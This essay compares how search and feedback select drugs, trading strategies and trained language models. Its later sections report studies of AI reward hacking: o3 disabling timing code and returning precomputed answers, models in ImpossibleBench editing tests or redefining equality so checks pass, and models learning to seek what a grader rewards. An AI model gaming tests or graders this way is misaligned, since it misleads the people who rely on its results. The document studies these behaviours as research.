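People can also stop using a drug quickly. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) report in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* that sales of encainide, flecainide and related drugs fell by 75% after CAST. They wrote to rebut the journalist Thomas Moore, who had alleged that the new heart drugs caused deaths on the scale of a war. US death rates from coronary disease fell steadily throughout the period, even while the drugs were popular, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that this rules out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. But even 6,000 extra deaths would have added only about 2.5 to an annual rate of 110 per 100,000, so one or two thousand could easily have gone unnoticed.

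These safeguards protect much less well against rare or delayed harm from a widely used drug. Staged exposure works only if the harm appears before the next stage begins, and withdrawal works only after someone has connected the harm to the drug. The diet drug fenfluramine was on the market for more than 24 years despite serious side effects. Withdrawal also can't undo earlier harm, such as the harm thalidomide caused to families.

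### Drugs found with AI

AI now helps companies choose targets, design molecules and predict which of them will be toxic. In early results, AI-discovered molecules have passed Phase 1 at a rate of 80% to 90%, against a historical 40% to 65%, but their Phase 2 success rate is about 40%, much the same as before. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) plausibly attributes this difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, which AI has become good at designing, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, a question AI has not yet made easier to answer.

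The comparison is weak because the dataset covers only about 60 molecules in clinical development, and the companies that made them were not a random sample. Only ten molecules had completed Phase 2, and four of those succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. These figures also can't be used to assess rare side effects, since Phase 1 trials are far too small to detect them.

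The most advanced test case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, an enzyme named TNIK, and to generate the molecule. The company went from target to a candidate ready for formal safety testing in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase 2a trial, which assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by 98.4 milliliters in patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those on placebo, according to *The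 Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so these averages are very uncertain, and their margins of error overlap. Adverse events included liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium. The drug's effect on survival is unknown because 12 weeks is too short to measure it. Lung capacity is another surrogate, though a better-founded one than premature heartbeats, because the disease directly impairs breathing.

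In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial. The trial will recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). The trial's main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity, with time until the disease gets worse as an important secondary measure. By the rule of three, even if all 320 patients took the drug and none had a particular reaction, the risk of that reaction could still be as high as about 1 in 107.

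Phases 2 and 3 together typically take 6.7 years, more than four times as long as Insilico needed to get from a target to a candidate. A faster search can supply more molecules to test, but it doesn't shorten a trial that has to measure the decline in patients' breathing over a year.

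## Market records and backtests from algorithmic trading

A trading firm can learn within minutes that a strategy is losing money, while a drug company waits years to find out whether a new molecule helps patients. But the firm learns this only after the strategy has started to trade. The earlier search that picked the strategy used records of past prices.

In algorithmic trading, computer programs choose what to buy and sell, or carry out orders that people have placed. Firms usually select strategies with a backtest, which simulates the profit a strategy would have made over some past period. Live prices move in response to the strategy's orders, unlike the recorded prices in a backtest, and other firms' programs react within a fraction of a second. Firms can therefore select a worthless strategy, and programs that each work well alone can cause a crash when they trade in the same market.

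### How backtests select worthless strategies

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, such as government bonds, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats government bonds by an average of 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 8 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. The US stock market's long-run ratio is roughly 0.4.

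A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1. Over y years, the standard deviation falls to about 1/√y. The best of N independent worthless strategies therefore has an expected measured ratio of m(N)/√y, where m(N) is the expected maximum from the bell-curve model. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculate in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that the best of ten worthless strategies has an expected measured ratio of 1.57 after a one-year backtest.

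They use this to calculate a minimum length for a backtest. To keep the expected ratio of the best worthless strategy below 1, a firm needs at least m(N)² years of data. With two years of data it can try about seven strategies, and with five years it can try 45. By the same formula, a search of 10,000 strategies needs about 15 years of data and a search of a million needs about 24. Longer backtests use older prices, but new kinds of traders and products keep changing the market, which makes historical data less useful for simulations (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*).

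Bailey and colleagues also ran such a search on about four years of daily prices, which they generated at random so that there was no pattern to find. They looked for the best rule that trades at a fixed time each month. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that would trigger an exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which gave 8,800 combinations. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard statistical test that ignored the other 8,799 gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. Many of the rules overlapped, so the search covered fewer than 8,800 independent rules. About 100 independent rules would be expected to produce a best ratio this high.

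*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 strategies written on Quantopian, an online platform for designing trading algorithms. The later results were also simulated, but they covered at least six months of prices from after each strategy's author had finished it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation of at most about 0.16. In the bell-curve model, the candidate that ranks first of 888 on such a weak score is only half a standard deviation better than average.

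The gap between backtest and later performance was wider for strategies whose developers had run more backtests. This is the closest thing in finance to a measurement of the effect of searching harder, although developers who run many backtests may also have started with weaker ideas. The trial was also short. Over six months, luck alone gives the Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of a strategy's quality would predict the result poorly.

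Searching through more strategies can also give worse results than not searching at all. When Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose gains tended to reverse, those with the best backtests had the worst later results. They think such reversals are common in finance because successful strategies attract too much money and economic cycles turn. Because they built the reversals into the simulation, it shows what happens if markets behave this way, but not how often they do.

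An overfitted strategy, one that fits chance patterns in past data, is usually ineffective, like most molecules that pass a weak screen. It makes nothing on average and still incurs trading costs. The losses grow if its owners trust the backtest and borrow heavily to enlarge their bets. A search can also favor a strategy because the backtest misses its main risk. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, describe a gamble that has a 98% chance of paying $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million. If a strategy took this gamble once a month, a one-year backtest would have a 78% chance of showing no losses. A search that ranked strategies by their Sharpe ratios would then rank it above strategies whose risks show up every month.

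### The quant losses of August 2007

Many of the funds that lost money in August 2007 were quantitative and market-neutral. They used mathematical models to choose stocks to buy and an equal value of others to sell short. Selling short means selling borrowed stock in the hope of buying it back for less. The effects of whole-market movements on the fund should then roughly cancel out. Yet in the middle of the month the press reported losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry.

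Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Every day it buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, August 7, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. The main market indexes had no unusual moves on the first two days.

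Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of stocks it owned, and its purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of stocks it had bet against. Other funds held many of the same positions, so they also lost money. Some cut their positions to limit the damage, which moved prices further against the rest. Prices rebounded once the selling stopped, but funds that had already sold missed part of the recovery. In a 2011 follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo use detailed transaction data to infer a burst of selling on August 1 from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and a longer one on August 6 from the opening until 1 p.m. From August 8, some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew.

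Borrowing could have turned the simulated strategy's three-day loss of 7% into a loss of about 30%. The strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998, before trading costs, but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money competed for the same profits. To earn the 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed positions about 4.4 times as large for the same capital.

Searching price history for strategies was at most an indirect cause of the losses. The simulated strategy lost money even though it follows a simple rule, published in 1990, that nobody had tuned. Khandani and Lo blame the sudden sales more than any breakdown in the models. But funds that search the same price history with similar methods and commercial software tend to end up with similar portfolios, and this overlap spread the losses. The simulated strategy had also shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term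 Capital Management was collapsing, so a backtest covering that crisis would have reassured traders instead of warning them.

The episode complicates the idea that corrective feedback reduces accidents. Each fund saw its losses quickly and sensibly reduced its risk, which worsened the losses for all of them.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

US stocks were already falling on May 6, 2010, because of fears about European government debt, when a mutual-fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 stock index. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the day's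 events in a joint report.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program begins selling, and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, are among the buyers |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, who now hold about 3,300 contracts, start selling them |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls 1.7% |
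| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 3:00 | Most individual stocks are back near their earlier prices |

The high-frequency traders raised trading volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. The selling program used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The fall spread to individual stocks as buyers withdrew, with a few shares trading for a cent and others for $100,000. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared.

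It is disputed how much the selling program was to blame. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied that its markets had worked properly, stressed the bad news from Europe, and noted that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. But the seller had sold as many contracts on one day in the previous year without a crash. That sale combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and it took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

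The high-frequency programs could contribute to the crash without malfunctioning. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual E-Mini trades and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Chiodo and Müller (2025) add in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* that a small trader helped trigger the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. His deception was deliberate misuse, but nobody planned how so many programs reacted.

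The fault in the selling program was that its specification left out price. People had written the 9% rule and could have explained every part of it. Firms had probably tuned some of the high-frequency programs on past data, but there is no evidence that this tuning caused the crash.

Simple rules can interact badly without any search. Chiodo and Müller describe two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 whose programs reset the price of a biology book every day. One set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together, these rules raised the price about 27% a day until it passed $23 million.

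### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US stocks. In July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, in time for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until the customer had enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares, without retesting Power Peg. After that change, the function would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

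From about 8 a.m. on August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Staff could not find the cause, and in trying to fix the problem they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. According to Chiodo and Müller, the loss wiped out 75% of the company's equity value. Another firm acquired Knight later that year.

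Programmers wrote all the code involved in this accident, and search played no part in it. An engineer who read the code could have worked out what would happen. Flint's argument that people understand the things they design depends on their keeping that understanding up to date, and Knight had not done so for a function it thought it had retired.

The 2007 and 2010 events arose mainly from interaction between firms, and the 2012 event from a failed installation, so they are weaker evidence about search than people often suppose. They are better evidence that automated systems, whether produced by search or by design, can do damage faster than people can understand it.

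### Traders that learn to collude

Search plays a much more direct part when a program learns by trading. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, US National Bureau of Economic Research, 2025) simulates a market in which several well-informed traders use reinforcement learning. Each one tries different order sizes, observes its profit, and gradually shifts towards the orders that have earned the most. The traders cannot communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate.

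A trader with private information about an asset's value can profit by trading on it, but large orders move the price and reveal the information. If all the informed traders traded less, each would earn more than under full competition, though any one of them could then gain for a while by trading more. In the simulations, the programs still learned to trade less and earned more than competitive profits.

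Dou and colleagues found two ways that trading programs could come to collude. When there was little random trading, an unusual price was a fairly reliable sign that somebody had traded too heavily. The programs learned to respond by trading heavily themselves, which made defection unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the cause was poor learning. A large order sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the program then rated large orders too low and stopped placing them, so it never got the results that could have corrected the error. Programs that learned in the same way acquired the same bias, and their profits rose because they all avoided large orders. Both mechanisms made prices less informative and left other investors worse off.

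This supports part of the hypothesis about AI. The programs found the profitable behavior because the simulated market responded to their orders. A backtest on fixed prices could not have taught them to punish a competitor. A bias can also produce collusion, so the programs don't have to be sophisticated to be dangerous. The simulated market had simple rules and only a few learning traders, so it shows that such collusion is possible but not that it happens on real exchanges. If it did, it would be hard to detect without messages between the parties, which are the usual evidence of an illegal agreement.

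### What regulators expect from AI traders

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and make a shock worse. It also said that models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, and that AI could collude or manipulate markets without its managers intending it or knowing.

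Jonathan Hall, a committee member, had set out the reasoning a year earlier in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Hall imagines a neural network that trades on estimates of what assets are really worth. If it outperforms human traders, investors will move their money to it and to similar systems. Markets may then be more efficient in ordinary times but react more uniformly to a shock. Hall compares this with the 1990s, when banks and funds rushed to copy the mathematical methods of Long-Term Capital Management. Hall also worries about systems that profit by predicting other traders' orders. If such a system predicts heavy selling, it can make money by selling first, even when the asset is already cheap.

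Hall stressed that these were possible future risks, not yet visible in markets. As Hall understood it, firms used neural networks to find trading signals but carried out the trades with simpler, more predictable programs. This practice limits what the search can do by keeping the neural network it produces under the control of a designed program. Hall also acknowledged that AI traders might be as varied as human ones.

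Crowding is still a problem even when no AI fails dramatically. In June and July 2025, several large quantitative funds lost money while widely shorted stocks rose. The losses built up over weeks, unlike those of August 2007.

### How markets contain failures

A position limit caps how much a trader or firm may hold, and an order limit blocks an order that is too large or too far from the current price. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind, and Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule.

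These controls can also fail partially. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares in London but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a program designed to sell gradually through the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order, and those sales caused a brief fall in several European markets.

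Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. This gives people time to notice that prices have become absurd and to place orders to buy, though it does not correct any program. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a five-second pause was enough. US exchanges now stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. Since the Flash Crash they have also paused trading in single stocks whose prices leave a band around their recent average. Pauses can also cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds made it hard to work out what a fund was worth when some of its holdings were not trading.

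Exchanges can also cancel completed trades, a remedy unavailable for a drug that has injured someone. After the Flash Crash they canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. An investor who had sold at half price fell short of that threshold and had to accept the loss. In Knight's case the exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, so the firm bore nearly all of its losses.

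Market-wide circuit breakers would not have helped much in August 2007, because the losses built up over three days in hundreds of stocks while the overall market moved too little to trigger them. Hall recommends that AI traders have built-in loss limits and a human supervisor with a kill switch. A kill switch would have saved Knight Capital a great deal of money. But if such safeguards make many firms stop buying or sell everything at once, they can deepen a crash.

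### Amount of search and richness of feedback

Bailey and colleagues write that investment managers can search through thousands or millions of options, which is about 10 to 20 bits by the best-of-N count. This is similar to screening a molecular library in the laboratory. The feedback differs greatly between the stages.

| Stage | Amount of search | What the feedback measures | What it leaves out |
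|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest by Bailey and colleagues | 8,800 rules, or about 13 bits | Simulated profit on about 1,000 daily prices | Any reaction to the strategy's own orders |
| Quantopian strategies | 888 strategies, each after its author's own backtests | Simulated profit over at least six later months | Any reaction to the strategy's own orders |
| Learning traders in a simulated market | Many rounds of reinforcement learning | Profit in a market that responds to each order | Real competitors, regulators and changing rules |
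| Live trading | Firms moving money between existing strategies | Real profit and loss, within seconds | Other firms' positions, and most kinds of crisis |

Live trading produces vast amounts of data, recorded to the microsecond, but very little of it concerns disasters. Daníelsson and colleagues note that a typical developed country has a financial crisis only once every 43 years, or about every 10,750 trading days. Each crisis also differs from the last. The researchers distinguish between risks that come from outside the market and risks that traders create by reacting to one another. Past data are good for measuring the first kind as long as traders act independently. In a crisis traders start to act alike, so records from calm years are of little use for predicting what their programs will do together.

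## Experiments on trained AI systems

Language models now learn partly from the results of their own actions, like the simulated traders that learned to collude, but only after a first stage of training in which their output affects nothing.

### How developers make a current model

In that first stage, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the right token more likely. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to set the model's 405 billion adjustable numbers. Companies seldom publish such figures for their best models. Newer models do not always use more training computation than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to *AI software progress*, a page by Epoch AI, a research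 group that tracks trends in AI.

Developers next train the model to imitate example answers, which teaches it how to set out a solution. They then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* gives students a recipe with more than 100,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, in which the model makes 16 to 64 attempts at each problem. Each attempt earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

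Developers also train the model against the scores of a reward model, which has learned from raters' choices between pairs of answers.

One pass through 100,000 problems produces 1.6 to 6.4 million graded attempts. That is 21 to 23 bits by the best-of-N count, similar to the largest laboratory drug screens. The count again understates the search, because training adjusts billions of numbers at every step. Total computation is not a reliable measure of search either. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the computation for reinforcement learning into generating attempts, updating the model and running the graders. A larger model uses more computation per token, so the same amount of computation allows fewer attempts or updates.

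Few companies reveal how much of their computation goes to reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, said its Composer 1.5 model used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the underlying model. Digital Applied claims that the same now holds at the leading laboratories, but Cursor specializes in code, which computers can grade easily, so its ratio may not be typical. Reinforcement learning's share of computation also understates its share of chip time. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that divided its computation equally between the two would spend two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

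Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning's share of computation should keep rising as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that it should. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share first rises and then falls, and pre-training gets the most computation.

### How much of the feedback comes from the real world

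Pre-training text records an enormous range of real events but, like the prices in a backtest, does not react to the model.

Graded tasks give the model feedback on its own output, such as whether a program it wrote runs or crashes. But most of these tasks are artificial, and reinforcement learning has worked best where the reward is easy to check, as in coding and mathematics, according to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis. Artificial tasks are less of a limitation in mathematics, because a correct proof is correct everywhere, whereas a program that passes a task's tests may still fail when real customers use it or when it runs with other people's software. A pass-or-fail grade also provides at most one bit of information, even for an attempt thousands of tokens long, while pre-training provides a correction at every token.

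Human raters usually judge an AI system's answer without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. In a 2017 experiment, a robotic hand trained on human ratings learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Users rate answers about their real work, but their ratings mostly record whether they liked the answer.

The hypothesis therefore puts AI too high on the feedback axis. A current model gets a vast amount of feedback about recorded and artificial situations, but much less about the results of its own actions in the world.

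### Searching harder against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the starting point for measuring how extra search affects a language model. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preference labels, then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score for the outputs.

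They measured optimization by how far the system's answers had moved from the original model's. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if both give every answer with the same probability. It grows as the system favors answers that the original would rarely give. Drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R, measured from the original model's average, follows

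R = d × (α − βd)

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. The score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn, n | KL divergence | Distance, d | Gold score, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
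| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four. The benefit would disappear at about 24 million answers. In the bell-curve model, more search never lowers the chosen answer's expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike any on which the proxy was reliable.

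The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A similar formula fits reinforcement learning, with β ln d in place of βd. The decline was slower when the proxy was larger or had more training data. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion adjustable numbers hardly changed the distance at which the score peaked. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models overoptimize sooner, but it is weak because the researchers tried only two sizes.

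Reinforcement learning moved the model much farther, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n selection did for the same gain. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing searches of the same kind, but not for comparing AI with drugs or circuits.

The formula also suggests that corrective feedback helps. If developers collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model at each of k equal stages, the final score under reinforcement learning should rise by βd ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

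Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula fits how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of rating data, so developers cannot use them to calculate how many ratings they need. In both sets of experiments a model acted as the judge, and the curves do not include human raters' mistakes. A fall in the score shows that the answers got worse, but does not show that they would hurt anyone.

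### Cheating on graded tasks

In 2016 an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Unlike a language model, it could not have recognized this as cheating, because it had no general knowledge of what a race was.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one task it reward-hacked in every run. METR suggests that this was partly because the RE-Bench tasks showed the model the entire scoring code. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that disabled part of the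 timing and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed.

When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, instructing o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. Even when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one similar case among the people who tried its tasks, although these people were paid more for higher scores.

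Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made cheating easier to count by altering the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the specification implied 2. The model was instructed to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so every pass was a violation of these instructions. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large, realistic software projects, but only 2.9% of tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which involve single functions.

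Some models edited the tests. Others added special cases for the tested inputs, counted calls to a function so that they could change its answer between calls, or redefined "equals" so that any comparison succeeded. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

These rates show what a model tends to do when it cannot both follow the instructions and pass the tests. They do not describe ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. Allowing several submissions with feedback on failed tests raised both the average honest success rate, from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on impossible tasks, from 33% to 38%.

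### Traits that spread without a reward

A search can also increase a trait that the objective never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read from the answers themselves, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait gain probability. Suppose 40% of answers follow a user's hint. If a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.15 and that of all others by 0.90, their share rises to 46%. This increase of 0.06 equals the covariance.

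To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, trained three copies of the model in each condition, and then gave the copies wrong hints. Two of the three copies trained with 75% accurate hints followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of the three trained with 90% accurate hints and one of the three trained with 50% accurate hints. Wrong hints had almost no effect on the copies trained with 10% or 25% accurate hints. Copies trained without hints answered 99% of questions correctly.

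This reward had no loophole, because it always identified the correct answer. The trait spread because following the hint often produced a correct answer during training. In the bell-curve model, this is a positive r, the correlation between score and unmeasured harm, which the experiment deliberately changed. The equation closely tracked the changes, but it can only account for them step by step and does not forecast a training run. Copies in the same condition differed from one another, which shows why a forecast would be hard.

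### Seeking reward

A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that is more worrying than one that has learned separate tricks for separate tasks. The two can be hard to tell apart because both score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them by changing what the model believes about its grader.

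Researchers took early and late versions of o3 from one reinforcement-learning run, which had no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI leaders preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

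| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of o3 was much more responsive to the grader's supposed wishes, and this made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 programming evaluations, Højmark and colleagues also compared pairs of authorities that did not include a grader. The models' preferences in these comparisons changed comparatively little during training, so a growing willingness to believe any document cannot easily explain the result. However, the trend towards the grader varied between evaluations, and all the o3 versions came from a single run.

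In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make a model seek reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

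One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, predicts that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simple model, an AI system can approach each kind of task with a trick specific to that kind or by reasoning about its grader, and it improves at both with practice. Suppose that training consists of 100,000 attempts. With ten kinds of task, each trick can be practiced 10,000 times, but with a thousand kinds, only 100 times. If reasoning about graders transfers perfectly between tasks, it can be practiced in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

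The post assumes that reasoning about the grader helps on average and transfers at least as well as local tricks, and it warns against taking its details seriously. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety in training therefore favors useful general skills as well as this undesirable one. For the hypothesis about AI, the prediction means that more kinds of feedback could remove many small exploits and still encourage a single broad one.

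### Do the habits carry over to new tasks?

Trained models and evolved programs exploit scores in similar ways. A candidate program evolved by GenProg deleted the files that held the right answers, and the models in *ImpossibleBench* edited the tests. Sakana's evolved kernels contained hardcoded answers for particular inputs, much like the special cases the models wrote. The Price equation can describe both training and evolution, and a researcher applied it to genetic algorithms in 1995.

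A language model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat when it writes other programs, answers questions or carries out tasks for users. An evolved sorting program that cheats by returning an empty list can fail only at sorting, because it has no other use.

METR's results are indirect evidence for this. Its evaluations give the model no reward, so any habit of cheating on them must come from somewhere else, and METR thinks o3 learned it in training. On one task, o3 often assumed the answers were stored nearby and tried to write code to read them, although none were there. But METR could not see what o3 had done in training.

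In a more direct comparison, Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. On average, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the unmodified model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the reward hacker's by 86. They also cite a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training.

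This is good evidence that cheating can carry over to new situations. It is much weaker evidence about how often that happens in commercial models, because the clearest cases come from models that researchers deliberately trained to cheat or that had no safety training.

### What reduces cheating

Some simple changes to the task worked very well. The figures below are from Zhong and colleagues.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Limit |
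|---|---|---|
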